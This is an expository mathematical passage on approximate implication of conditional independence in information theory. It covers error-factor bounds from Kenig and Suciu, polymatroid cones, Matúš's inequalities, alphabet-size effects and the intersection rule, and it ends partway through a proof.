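If there are m premises and none is off by more than ε, the bound is min(|A|,|B|) · mε.

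### Marginal statements

For marginal premises, Kenig's 2021 paper claimed a factor of |A|·|B|. The proof relied on a lemma that whenever marginal premises imply "a is independent of b given C", a single premise has a on one side, b on the other, and every variable of C on one side or the other. This lemma is false. If a is independent of b, and a and b together are independent of c, then a is independent of b given c. But "a is independent of b" doesn't mention c, and the other premise has a and b on the same side. The two premises' errors do bound the conclusion's:

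I(a;b|c) ≤ I(a;bc) = I(a;b) + I(a;c|b) ≤ I(a;b) + I(ab;c).

Kenig's 2023 proof gives the better factor min(|A|,|B|), the same as for saturated premises, without using that lemma. As before, the main step is to prove a factor of 1 when one side of the conclusion is a single variable a.

Two-row tables are not enough here, so Kenig uses parity to find a suitable premise. Suppose the conclusion is "A is independent of B given C". Let every variable be an independent fair coin toss, except for one variable in A, which records whether the number of heads among the other variables of A, B and C is odd. If we leave out any one of the conclusion's variables, the rest are independent, so every premise that doesn't mention all of the conclusion's variables holds exactly. But the conclusion fails by 1 bit. If the implication is valid, some premise must therefore mention every variable in A, B and C,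 with some of them on each side of the independence.

For a conclusion "a is independent of B given C", Kenig first drops the variables that the conclusion doesn't mention, which cannot raise the premises' errors. Kenig then moves variables from C to B wherever the premises allow it, which cannot lower the conclusion's error. The premise found by the parity argument now divides a, B and C between its two sides. If a is on one side and all of B is on the other, this premise alone bounds the conclusion's error.

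Otherwise, some of B is on a's side and some is on the other. Let B₁ be the part on a's side and B₂ the part opposite, so that

I(a;B|C) = I(a;B₁|C) + I(a;B₂|B₁C).

One part of the premise's error bounds I(a;B₂|B₁C). Another part is the error of the marginal statement obtained by dropping B₂ from the premise. This marginal statement and the other premises imply that a is independent of B₁ given C, so by induction their errors bound I(a;B₁|C). The premise's error again counts only once.

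### Where the factor is known to be 1

The bound min(|A|,|B|) gives a factor of 1 whenever one side of the conclusion is a single variable. Kenig and Suciu prove the same factor in two more cases, both with saturated premises.

One is when the conclusion is a functional dependency, whatever its size. If an employee's number determines the department, and the department determines the building, then the number determines the building, with

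H(building|number) ≤ H(department|number) + H(building|department).

The theorem extends this to any conclusion Z → X that follows from functional dependencies and saturated statements. Its proof takes a variable u out of X, leaving X′, and splits the conclusion's error into H(u|Z) + H(X′|uZ). Each premise also splits into a part that bounds H(u|Z) and a part that bounds H(X′|uZ). If u is in A, for example, and A₁ is the part of A that lies in Z, the premise "A is independent of B given C" splits into

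I(A;B|C) = I(uA₁;B|C) + I(A₂;B|uA₁C),

where A₂ is the rest of A. If u is in C, the whole premise goes towards H(X′|uZ). Repeating this for each variable of X spends every premise once. For an independence between two sets, this split can fail, because bounding the error for the first variable of A may use up the variables of B that the next one needs.

For a functional dependency with ten columns on the right-hand side, Kenig and Suciu's factor of 1 is better than the factor of 10 from Kenig's later theorem.

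The other case is when the premises are pairwise disjoint and the conclusion, like the premises, is saturated. "Disjoint" has a technical meaning here: for any two premises, one side of one of them lies entirely inside the condition of the other. No two-row table can then violate both, because its rows would have to agree on that whole side and also differ in it. For example, "a is independent of b, c and d together" and "b is independent of c and d together given a" are disjoint, since a is one side of one statement and the condition of the other. They imply that a and b together are independent of c and d together, and

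I(ab;cd) = I(a;cd) + I(b;cd|a) ≤ I(a;bcd) + I(b;cd|a).

Kenig and Suciu prove the general case with an information diagram, in which each independence statement corresponds to a region whose total is the statement's error. The premises' regions don't overlap, and together they cover the conclusion's region. This alone does not bound the conclusion's error, because parts of a diagram can be negative. But the part of each premise's region that lies outside the conclusion's region is a sum of conditional mutual informations, so its total cannot be negative. The conclusion's error is therefore at most the sum of the premises' errors.

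### Does any implication need more than 1?

The worst factor in either family is at least 1, since every statement implies itself. Kenig and Suciu left open whether it is exactly 1 for saturated premises. Neither their paper nor Kenig's gives an example from these families that requires a factor above 1, and Kenig doesn't claim that n/2 is the best possible bound. Kenig and Suciu do give an example with a larger factor, but its premises are neither all saturated nor all marginal.

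Some implications have a factor of 1 although none of the theorems above proves it. Suppose a and c together are independent of b and d together, and a and d together are independent of b and c together. Then a and b together are independent of c and d together. With four variables in total, all three statements are both saturated and marginal. The premises are not disjoint, since neither has a condition, and both sides of the conclusion have two variables, so Kenig's bound is 2. But writing everything in entropies gives

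I(ac;bd) + I(ad;bc) − I(ab;cd) = I(a;b) + I(a;b|cd) + I(c;d|a) + I(c;d|b).

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors. If a and c are copies of one fair coin toss and b and d are constant, the first premise holds exactly, while the second premise and the conclusion each have an error of 1 bit. The bound therefore fails if the sum is multiplied by any factor smaller than 1.

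In fact, no counterexample exists with four variables or fewer. The only conclusion that Kenig's bound leaves undecided there is, up to renaming, "a and b together are independent of c and d together". For saturated premises, a two-row table whose rows differ in every column shows that at least one premise has no condition. There are three possibilities, apart from the conclusion itself being a premise:

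- A premise without a condition has one variable on one side, say a. It bounds I(a;cd). The other premises imply that b is independent of c and d together given a, and this conclusion has a factor of 1.
- The premises include both statements from the example above, and the identity applies.
- The premises include only one of those two, say I(ac;bd) = 0. Two-row tables then show that two other premises must bound I(b;d|ac) and I(a;c|bd), and the Shannon inequalities give I(ab;cd) ≤ I(ac;bd) + I(b;d|ac) + I(a;c|bd).

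The same kind of check works for marginal premises. In the last case, the other two premises bound I(a;c) and I(b;d) instead. The sum I(ac;bd) + I(a;c) + I(b;d) is the total correlation of the four variables, which is at least I(ab;cd).

With five variables, the conclusion can have two variables on one side and two or three on the other. Kenig's factor of 2 is the best bound these results give for every such case. A limited search for work published after Kenig's 2023 paper found no proof that the factor is always 1, no example that needs a larger factor, and no general bound below n/2.

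## Implications provable from Shannon's inequalities: a factor of at least 3, with no good upper bound

The n/2 bound for saturated and marginal premises does not apply when premises and conclusions can take any form. But an implication that holds for every polymatroid, and so can be proved from Shannon's inequalities alone, always has a finite error factor. The size of this factor is an open question. It can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the known upper bounds grow much faster.

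### A cone with finitely many edges

A polymatroid on n variables is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty set of variables, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The polymatroids form a cone with its tip at the origin, because adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another polymatroid. There are finitely many Shannon inequalities, and each one cuts the space along a flat surface, so the cone has flat sides and finitely many edges, like an endless pyramid. Every polymatroid is a sum of polymatroids that lie on these edges.

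The errors of premises and conclusions are sums and differences of entropies, so they add up in the same way. Suppose h = r₁ + … + r_m, where each rᵢ lies on an edge. If the premises' errors are all zero on rᵢ, the conclusion's error is zero there too, because the implication holds exactly. On every other edge, the conclusion's error is a fixed multiple of the premises' summed error. Let λ be the largest of these multiples. Then

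conclusion(h) = Σ conclusion(rᵢ) ≤ λ · Σ premises(rᵢ) = λ · premises(h).

No smaller λ works, because it would fail on the edge with the largest multiple. Kenig and Suciu use a similar argument about cones to prove that λ is finite, and note that the result was already known.

The same argument can be drawn in two dimensions. Each polymatroid is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the premises' summed error and whose vertical coordinate is the conclusion's error. The points fill a wedge between two straight lines from the origin. If the implication holds exactly, the wedge touches the vertical axis only at the origin, so its upper line has a finite slope, which is λ.

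A cone with a curved side may have no such line. In the earlier example with y² ≤ x·z, if we plot x horizontally and y vertically, some points lie so close to the vertical axis that no line through the origin, however steep, stays above them all. This can also happen with the entropies of real distributions, because their cone is partly curved.

The argument also works for narrower classes. Kenig and Suciu consider sums of the two-row tables that served as a test for saturated premises. The edges are then the tables themselves, on which every independence is off by 0 or 1 bit, so the factor is always 1. They apply this to shopping baskets. A basket that contains A and B but not D either has C without D, or lacks C and so has A but neither the pair B and C nor the pair C and D. The number of baskets with A and B but not D is therefore at most the number with C but not D plus the number with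 A but neither of those pairs.

### All the edges for three variables

For three variables there are eight edges, which *Entropy Functions on Two-Dimensional Faces of Polymatroidal Region of Degree Four* (2025) groups into four types. This is few enough to work out a factor by hand. Take these four premises:

- Z is constant, with error H(Z).
- Y and Z determine X, with error H(X|YZ).
- X and Z determine Y, with error H(Y|XZ).
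- X is independent of Y, with error I(X;Y).

If all four hold, X and Y determine each other and are also independent, so both must be constant. The conclusion's error is H(XY).

| Polymatroid on the edge | Number of edges | Premises' summed error | H(XY) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is a coin toss, X and Y are constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X or Y is a coin toss, the other two are constant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
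| Two variables are copies of one toss, the third is constant | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three are copies of one toss | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| X and Y are separate tosses, Z records whether they differ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The error factor is 2. The first seven edges are two-row tables, and only the last one has a ratio above 1.

A direct proof shows where the 2 comes from. The chain rule gives H(X|Y) ≤ H(Z) + H(X|YZ) and H(Y|X) ≤ H(Z) + H(Y|XZ). Since H(XY) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X) + I(X;Y), it follows that

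H(XY) ≤ 2·H(Z) + H(X|YZ) + H(Y|XZ) + I(X;Y).

The proof uses the premise that Z is constant twice, and when Z records whether two tosses differ, both uses are needed.

### An upper bound from whole numbers

The edges also give an upper bound that holds for every implication. As *Entropy Functions on Two-Dimensional Faces of Polymatroid Region Spanned by a Matroid* (2026) notes, each edge contains a polymatroid with whole-number values, because the inequalities that bound the cone have whole-number coefficients. If the premises' summed error isn't zero on such a polymatroid, it is at least 1. The ratio is then at most the conclusion's error, which is at most the joint entropy of all the variables. The upper bound therefore depends on how large these whole numbers can be.

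*Sticky polymatroids on at most five elements* (2019) lists the basic inequalities that bound the cone. I(a;b|K) is never negative for single variables a and b and any set K of other variables, and dropping one variable from the full set never raises the entropy. All other Shannon inequalities follow from these. On an edge, 2ⁿ − 2 independent basic inequalities hold with equality, which fixes all 2ⁿ − 1 numbers up to a common multiple. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each number, up to sign, as a determinant with 2ⁿ − 2 rows and entries 0, 1 or −1.

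A determinant with N rows is a sum of N! products, each of which is 0, 1 or −1 here, so its absolute value is at most N!. Kenig and Suciu state a general bound of this kind for n variables, λ ≤ (2ⁿ)!, which is about 2·10¹³ when n = 4.

A sharper estimate follows from a short calculation. Hadamard's inequality limits a determinant to the product of the lengths of its rows. A basic inequality contains at most four entropies, each with coefficient 1 or −1, so each row has length at most √4 = 2. Hence

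λ ≤ 2^(2ⁿ − 2),

which is 16,384 for four variables.

*Attempting the impossible* (Csirmaz and Csirmaz, 2024) observes that, apart from the n edges on which a single variable has all the entropy, every edge consists of polymatroids in which any n − 1 variables determine the last one. Using this to eliminate n unknowns leaves inequalities that still have at most four entries of 1 or −1. The same calculation then gives a smaller bound, λ ≤ 2^(2ⁿ − n − 2), which is 1,024 for four variables but still has 305 digits for ten.

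### An inequality with coefficients 3 and 2

Kenig and Suciu at first conjectured that every implication that holds for all polymatroids has a factor of 1. They gave this up because of an inequality with six variables that goes back to Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2009), in *Linear rank inequalities on five or more variables*:

H(Z) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E) + 3·H(Z|A) + 2·H(Z|B).

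The premises are that A and B each determine Z, and that the four independences hold. The conclusion is that Z is constant.

The proof uses a lemma of Dougherty and colleagues for replacing one variable with another:

I(Z;S|T) ≤ I(R;S|T) + H(Z|R).

Replacing R with Z costs at most H(Z|R), the uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known. We can apply the lemma as follows:

1. In I(A;B|C), replace both A and B with Z. Since I(Z;Z|C) = H(Z|C), this gives H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B).
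2. Do the same with D in place of C, which gives H(Z|D) ≤ I(A;B|D) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B).
3. In I(C;D|E), replace both C and D with Z, which gives H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D).
4. In I(A;E), replace A with Z, which gives I(Z;E) ≤ I(A;E) + H(Z|A).

H(Z) is the sum of H(Z|E) and I(Z;E). Adding up the costs gives three times H(Z|A) and twice H(Z|B).

Dougherty and colleagues gave 5 as large enough for both coefficients. Kenig and Suciu report that 3 and 2 are enough and that neither can be reduced. They checked both claims with ITIP, a program that tests whether an inequality follows from Shannon's inequalities.

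One polymatroid is enough to show that the factor is at least 3. Let B be a copy of Z, and give the sets of the other five variables these values:

| Value | Sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | E |
| 3 | Z, C, D |
| 4 | A, ZC, ZD, ZE, CE, DE |
| 5 | ZA, AC, AD, CD, ZCD, ZCE, ZDE |
| 6 | AE and all remaining sets |

A calculation confirms that these numbers satisfy all the basic inequalities. The four independences hold exactly, and H(Z|B) = 0. Only the premise "A determines Z" fails, with H(Z|A) = 5 − 4 = 1, while H(Z) = 3.

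This polymatroid can't come from a system of parities, in which every variable is a list of parities of independent fair coin tosses. Such systems are examples of what Dougherty and colleagues call the linear case, and in that case they prove that

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E).

The replacement lemma also gives H(Z) ≤ I(A;B) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B). Together, these inequalities reduce the coefficients 3 and 2 to 1. The factor for this implication could therefore be below 3 for real distributions in general, although it is exactly 3 for polymatroids.

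### Does the factor grow with the number of variables?

We can make the chain of replacements longer. Suppose A₀ and B₀ are independent given A₁ and also given B₁, A₁ and B₁ are independent given A₂ and also given B₂, and so on for k levels, until A_k and B_k are independent without any condition. If A₀ and B₀ both determine Z, then Z is constant. Each level doubles the number of replacements, so when the independences hold exactly,

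H(Z) ≤ 2ᵏ·H(Z|A₀) + 2ᵏ·H(Z|B₀).

*Conditionally independent random variables* proves the same bound. Dougherty and colleagues generalise the pattern to trees of independence statements, where each branch ending in A or B adds one H(Z|A) or H(Z|B) term to the bound.

The bounds multiply in this way whenever the conclusion of one implication serves as a premise of the next. But their product is only an upper bound on the factor. Showing that the factor is that large requires a single polymatroid that reaches the bound at every level at once.

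The implication with three variables and factor 2 does allow this, as the following calculation shows. Start with a variable W₀, and let each level j add two variables, Xⱼ and Yⱼ. Write Wⱼ for this pair. The first premise is that W₀ is constant. Each level then adds three more:

- Yⱼ and Wⱼ₋₁ determine Xⱼ.
- Xⱼ and Wⱼ₋₁ determine Yⱼ.
- Xⱼ is independent of Yⱼ.

If all the premises hold, every variable is constant. At each level, the proof for three variables bounds H(Wⱼ) by 2·H(Wⱼ₋₁) plus the errors of that level's premises. After k levels, the coefficient of H(W₀) is 2ᵏ, and the other coefficients are smaller.

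We can reach this bound by building the variables from the last level down. Let X_k and Y_k be independent strings of 2ᵏ⁻¹ fair coin tosses. For each position, we record whether the two strings differ, which gives a string of 2ᵏ⁻¹ independent fair bits. We cut this string in half to get X_{k−1} and Y_{k−1}, and repeat until a single bit, W₀, is left. For two levels, X₂ and Y₂ have two tosses each, X₁ and Y₁ are one bit each, and W₀ indicates whether X₁ and Y₁ differ.

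Every premise holds exactly except the first, which is off by 1 bit. The conclusion that W_k is constant is off by 2ᵏ bits. There are n = 2k + 1 variables, so the error factor is exactly

λ = 2^((n − 1)/2).

The factor is 2 for three variables, 4 for five, 8 for seven and 1,024 for 21. It therefore grows exponentially with n, for real distributions as well as for polymatroids. Only one premise fails, so the number of failing premises doesn't explain the growth. The alphabets in this example grow quickly, though. With 21 variables, X₁₀ and Y₁₀ have 512 bits each.

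Both this implication and the one with coefficients 3 and 2 use premises that some variables determine others. Such a premise counts as the conditional independence of a variable from itself. The examples don't show how fast the factor can grow if every statement must be about separate variables.

### The largest factor for small n

For a given n, each edge has a ratio, which is the joint entropy of all the variables divided by the smallest non-zero value among the quantities that the basic inequalities require to be non-negative. The largest factor that any implication can have is the highest of these ratios.

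No implication can exceed this ratio, because the conclusion's error is at most the total entropy and the premises' summed error is either zero or at least the smallest non-zero value. The edge with the highest ratio gives an implication that reaches it. For each basic inequality that holds with equality on that edge, the implication has a premise stating that the inequality's quantity is zero. Only polymatroids on the edge satisfy all of these premises. The last premise is the statement with the smallest non-zero value on the edge. Only the zero polymatroid satisfies this one as well, so the premises together imply that all the variables are constant, and this implication has exactly the claimed ratio on the chosen edge.

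For four variables, the highest ratio comes from the earlier polymatroid whose values no distribution can produce. Its total is 4 and I(X;Y) = 1, so the largest factor is 4. For five variables, the polymatroid on Z, A, C, D and E in the table above also lies on an edge. Its total is 6 and H(Z|A) = 1, so the largest factor is at least 6.

| Variables | Basic inequalities | Edges | Largest factor | Bound from Hadamard, 2^(2ⁿ − n − 2) | (2ⁿ)! |
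|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 28 | 41 | 4 | 1,024 | 2·10¹³ |
| 5 | 85 | 117,983 | at least 6 | 3·10⁷ | 3·10³⁵ |
| 6 | 246 | more than 3.9·10¹¹ | at least 6 | 7·10¹⁶ | 10⁸⁹ |

The largest factors come from calculations. The edge counts for five and six variables come from Csirmaz and Csirmaz, whose lists leave out the n edges with a single variable. The bound from Hadamard's inequality is already 4 times too large for three variables and 256 times too large for four. A program could compute the exact value for five variables from the complete list of edges.

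No complete list of the edges exists for six variables. Csirmaz and Csirmaz generated 360 billion edges and expect the total to be 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. A better general bound would require understanding what the edges have in common, but *Sticky polymatroids on at most five elements* notes that the lists for up to five variables did not come with a description of any structural property.

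### Computing the factor of a given implication

To find the factor of one particular implication, we don't need to list the edges. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints, finds it directly. The unknowns are the 2ⁿ − 1 numbers of a polymatroid. The program maximises the conclusion's error under these constraints:

- All the basic inequalities hold.
- The premises' summed error is at most 1.

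If the implication holds for all polymatroids, the maximum is λ. If it doesn't, there is no maximum, because some polymatroid satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion, and scaling it up makes the violation arbitrarily large. For the implication with Z constant and X independent of Y, the program has 7 unknowns and 10 constraints, and its maximum is 2.

Every linear program has a second version, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual looks for the smallest λ for which

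λ · (sum of the premises' errors) − (conclusion's error)

is a sum of non-negative multiples of the quantities in the basic inequalities. Those multiples are a complete proof of the bound, and anyone can check it by adding them up. ITIP solves a related problem, since it tests whether the bound holds for a value of λ that the user supplies.

The size of the program limits this method. A program with n variables has n + (n(n−1)/2) · 2ⁿ⁻² basic inequalities. Each additional variable roughly triples this number when n is small and more than doubles it when n is large. Six variables give 246 inequalities with 63 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily even though the cone has hundreds of billions of edges or more. Ten variables give 11,530 inequalities, and 20 give about 50 million, with more than a million unknowns. Variables that appear in neither the premises nor the conclusion don't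 count toward n, because we can drop them without changing λ.

The program also maximizes over all polymatroids, not just the entropies of real distributions, so its maximum may exceed the factor for real distributions. Suciu describes a similar gap for bounds on the size of a database query's output, where the polymatroid bound is computable but not always tight. The bound based on real entropies is tight, but nobody knows whether it is computable.

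For larger systems, a proof by hand gives an upper bound on λ and a single example gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, they determine λ without a linear program. For the chain of parities with 21 variables, a linear program would need about 110 million basic inequalities, but we already know from the doubling argument and the strings of coin tosses that the factor is exactly 1,024.

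## Implications with no fixed factor, and the role of alphabet size

An implication that Shannon's inequalities can prove has a finite error factor, because the cone of polymatroids has finitely many edges. Other implications hold for every probability distribution but need stronger inequalities to prove, and some of these implications have no finite factor. The error in the conclusion can then be thousands of times the error in the premises, and the size of the conclusion's error can depend on how many values the variables take.

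### Four premises without a factor

Kenig and Suciu give an example with four premises:

- C is independent of D given A.
- C is independent of D given B.
- A is independent of B.
- B is independent of C given D.

The conclusion is that C is independent of D. The example comes from Kaced and Romashchenko's *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012), which builds on earlier work by Matúš. With a fifth premise, that B is independent of D given C, the Zhang–Yeung inequality gives an error factor of at most 2. Without that premise, the implication still holds exactly, but no finite factor bounds the error.

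To see why it holds exactly, we can use a lemma known as the double Markov property. If C is independent of D given B, and of B given D, then there is a variable W with two properties. B and D each determine W, and C is independent of B and D together given W. The rest takes three steps:

1. A is independent of B, and B determines W, so A is independent of W.
2. C is independent of D given A, and D determines W, so C is independent of W given A. Together with step 1, this makes W independent of A and C together, and so of C.
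3. C is independent of W, and of D given W, so C is independent of D.

Now toss a fair coin B, and let A be a rare event with probability 2ε, independent of the coin. Usually A doesn't happen, and then D is a copy of B and C is 0. When A does happen, D is 0 and C is the opposite of B. This gives four possible outcomes:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
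| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Each value of A or B fixes either C or D, so the first two premises hold exactly. The third holds by construction. Only the fourth fails, with I(B;C|D) ≈ 2.89ε², while the conclusion's error is I(C;D) ≈ ε. For ε = 0.01, the conclusion's error is 0.0098 bits and the fourth premise's is 0.00029 bits, a ratio of 34. For ε = 0.0001, the ratio is about 3,500. The ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite factor works.

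The exact proof fails here because a tiny change in the probabilities can take W from one bit of information to none. If ε is zero, D always equals B, and W can be the whole coin toss. For any positive ε, W must be constant, because B = 1 occurs with both values of D, and D = 0 occurs with both values of B.

### A square root in place of a factor

The conclusion's error still goes to zero with the premises' errors, only more slowly. This follows from a family of inequalities that Matúš proved, one for each whole number k from 1 up. In the four-variable form that follows from Kaced and Romashchenko's statement, they are

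I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C).

For k = 1 this is the Zhang–Yeung inequality. The last term, I(B;D|C), is not the error of any premise, but its coefficient shrinks as k grows. If the premises hold exactly, only this term remains, and letting k grow shows that I(C;D) is zero.

Suppose instead that each premise is off by at most δ. The coefficients of the four premises add up to k + 4. I(B;D|C) is at most H, the logarithm of the number of values of B or of D, whichever is smaller. Hence

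I(C;D) ≤ (k+4)δ + H/k.

A small k leaves a large second term, and a large k multiplies the premises' errors. The best choice is k ≈ √(H/δ), which makes the two parts about equal:

I(C;D) ≤ about 2√(δH).

For δ = 0.0001 and H = 1 bit, we take k = 100 and get a bound of about 0.02 bits. For H = 1,000 bits, the best k is about 3,162 and the bound rises to 0.63 bits.

Kenig and Suciu print the coefficient of I(B;C|D) as (k−1)/2, which would give a bound of (k+3)δ. With that coefficient the inequality fails for k = 1, and the four-outcome distribution with the names C and D swapped is a counterexample. The difference hardly affects the bound when k is large.

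The same distribution shows that the square root is unavoidable. Its largest premise error is δ ≈ 2.89ε², and its conclusion error is about ε, or 0.59√δ. For binary variables and small δ, the largest possible conclusion error therefore lies between about 0.59√δ and 2√δ. At δ = 0.0001, this range is 0.006 to 0.02 bits. Halving the guaranteed error requires premise errors four times smaller.

### Why alphabet size matters here

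H can't be dropped from the bound either. Take m independent copies of the four-outcome distribution, and treat the m copies of each variable as one variable. B and D now have 2ᵐ values each, so H = m bits. All entropies are m times as large, so the premise is off by 2.89mε² and the conclusion by about mε.

Copying can't change a finite factor, but here we can make ε smaller as m grows, so that the premise's error stays fixed at δ. This requires ε ≈ 0.59√(δ/m), and the conclusion is then off by about

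mε ≈ 0.59√(δm).

With δ = 0.0001 and m = 1,000 copies, the conclusion is off by 0.19 bits, compared with 0.006 bits for a single copy. The square root of H in the bound therefore reflects real growth in the error, not a weakness in Matúš's inequality.

The number of variables can also affect the bound through alphabet size, because B and D may each stand for a group of variables. A group of 1,000 binary variables can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint values. The error bound then grows with the square root of the number of variables in the smaller group. The sizes of A and C don't affect the bound. If B or D is a single binary variable, H is 1 bit however large the other three are.

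### A general repair with an added term

Kenig and Suciu prove that a similar trade-off is available much more widely. Their theorem covers every implication between conditional independences that holds for all distributions and also for limits of their entropies. These limits are lists of numbers that the entropies of real distributions can approach as closely as one likes, but may never reach. For every ε > 0 there is then a finite λ such that

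error of the conclusion ≤ λ · (summed error of the premises) + ε · (entropy of all the variables together).

The earlier example with three numbers, where y² ≤ x·z, shows how such a repair works. No multiple of x bounds y, but for every ε > 0

y ≤ x/ε + (ε/4)·z,

because the right-hand side is never less than √(x·z). A smaller ε reduces the part that depends on z and increases the multiplier of x.

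The proof of the theorem starts from the set of all inequalities that hold for every distribution. Allowing any multiples of the premises' errors on the larger side gives a bigger set, which may lack part of its own boundary. The desired inequality, which bounds the conclusion's error by the premises' errors alone, can lie on the missing part. In that case, for any ε > 0, there is still a valid inequality whose coefficients are each within ε/2ⁿ of the desired ones. There are fewer than 2ⁿ non-empty sets of variables, and none has more entropy than all the variables together, so the differences add up to at most ε times the total entropy.

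The total entropy of n variables with N values each can be as large as n · log N. For 100 variables with 256 values each, that is 800 bits, so keeping the second term within 0.01 bits requires an ε of at most 0.0000125. If λ were about 1/(2ε), as in Matúš's inequality, it would be about 40,000 at that ε. Keeping the first term within 0.01 bits would then require the premises' summed error to be at most about 0.00000025 bits.

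The bound's usefulness depends on how fast λ rises as ε falls, which the theorem doesn't specify. Suppose that λ were 2^(1/ε), the total entropy were 1 bit, and the premises' errors summed to 0.0001 bits. The best choice of ε would then give a bound of 0.15 bits. Halving this bound would require reducing the summed error by a factor of several hundred. If the bound were proportional to the square root of the summed error, a factor of four would be enough.

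### A line and a parabola

Changing one premise can make the effect of alphabet size much stronger. The first three premises, with "A is independent of B given C" in place of the fourth, also imply that C is independent of D. This follows from a result that Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997: if I(A;B) and I(A;B|C) are both zero, then I(C;D) is at most I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

Kaced and Romashchenko test this implication with a geometric construction. They use points whose two coordinates come from a finite number system with q elements, such as the remainders after division by an odd prime q. The variables are chosen as follows:

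1. C is a random line that isn't vertical.
2. A and B are two points on C, picked independently, so they coincide with probability 1/q.
3. D is a random parabola that meets C at A and B and nowhere else. If A and B coincide, C is a tangent to D.

By construction, A and B are independent given C. The line and the parabola are also independent given either point. The only premise that fails is that A is independent of B, since two different points on C never have the same horizontal coordinate. Its error is (log q)/q. But nearly half of all lines miss any given parabola, so knowing D rules out almost half the possible lines, and

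I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q.

As q grows, the premise's error approaches zero and the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit. At q = 101, these errors are 0.066 and 0.99 bits. The premise's error falls to 0.0001 bits when q is about 174,000. At that size, the line and each point have about 35 bits of entropy each, and the parabola has about 52.

With B at 35 bits and premise errors of 0.0001, Matúš's inequality would limit the error in the first implication to 0.12 bits, but the error in the second is almost one bit. The two implications share three premises and the same conclusion, so this difference is hard to predict from the premises.

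Kaced and Romashchenko also prove that the 1997 fact behind this implication fails for some limits of entropies. If that fact had a bound like Kenig and Suciu's, the bound would carry over to those limits and the fact would hold there too, so no such bound exists.

For any fixed alphabet sizes, though, an implication that holds for all distributions has a bound on the conclusion's error that goes to zero with the premises' errors. If it didn't, there would be a sequence of distributions whose premise errors went to zero while the conclusion error stayed above some positive level. With a fixed number of outcomes, a subsequence must converge to a distribution. By continuity, that distribution would satisfy the premises exactly and violate the conclusion. In the construction with lines and parabolas, the alphabets keep growing, so there is no such distribution to converge to.

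### The intersection rule

Even this weaker guarantee disappears for a rule that holds only for some distributions. The intersection rule concerns three variables, or three groups of variables:

If A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together.

The rule fails if A, B and C are all copies of one coin toss. Once C is known, B gives no further information about A, and once B is known, neither does C, but B and C together determine A. The usual safeguard is to assume a strictly positive distribution, in which every combination of values has positive probability.

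Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, surveys weaker conditions. One uses a graph with a node for each value of B and each value of C, and a link between b and c if they can occur together. If the graph is connected, the rule holds for every A. The reason is that whenever b and c can occur together, the two premises give

p(a|b) = p(a|b,c) = p(a|c).

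A's distribution is therefore the same at both ends of every link, and so throughout a connected graph. For three binary variables, the rule can fail only if B and C determine each other, so that they are always equal or always different. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that its result has a measure-theoretic counterpart in work by Dawid from 1980, with necessary and sufficient conditions.

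Another of Boege's conditions connects the intersection rule to the first example of this section. Two of that example's premises, that C is independent of D given B and of B given D, are the rule's premises with different letters. The other two describe an extra variable A that makes the rule hold for every distribution.

Without such a variable, a rare link can satisfy the exact condition and still do almost nothing. Let A be a fair coin toss, and let B and C be copies of it, each flipped independently with a small probability p. All eight combinations of values are possible, so the intersection rule applies. With h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and r = 2p(1−p) for the probability that B and C differ, the errors are

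I(A;B|C) = I(A;C|B) = h(r) − h(p), and I(A;BC) = 1 + h(r) − 2h(p).

| Flip rate p | Premises' summed error | Conclusion's error | Ratio | Least likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.119 | 0.979 | 8.2 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.9998 | 393 | 0.000000005 |

The conclusion's error approaches 1 bit as the premises' errors approach zero, even though every variable is binary. Adding a term of ε times the total entropy wouldn't help, because the total entropy is only about 1 bit. The argument about converging distributions doesn't apply either, because the strictly positive distributions here converge to one that isn't strictly positive, in which the three variables are exact copies of each other.

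Kenig proves that for every finite λ, there is a strictly positive distribution for which the error in the intersection rule's conclusion exceeds λ times the summed error of its premises. Kenig's example gives each variable four bits, but its main part is again three bits that nearly always agree. Strict positivity therefore makes the exact rule valid, but it does not bound the conclusion's error by any fixed multiple of the premises' error.

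### A bound from the smallest probability

A factor does exist if no pair of values of B and C is too rare. A limited search found no published bound of this kind, but a short calculation gives one. Let p_max and p_min be the largest and smallest probabilities of any pair (b,c). Then

I(A;BC) ≤ (p_max/p_min) · [I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B)].

The proof compares the true distribution with one in which all N pairs (b,c) are equally likely and p(a|b,c) is unchanged:

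1. B and C are independent in the second distribution, so I(A;C) ≤ I(A;C|B) there. By the chain rule, I(A;BC) is then at most I(A;C|B) + I(A;B|C).
2. Each of these errors is an average over the pairs (b,c) of a KL divergence from p(a|b,c) to the reference distribution that makes the average smallest. Making all pairs equally likely multiplies the weight of each pair by at most 1/(N·p_min), so the premises' errors grow by at most this factor.
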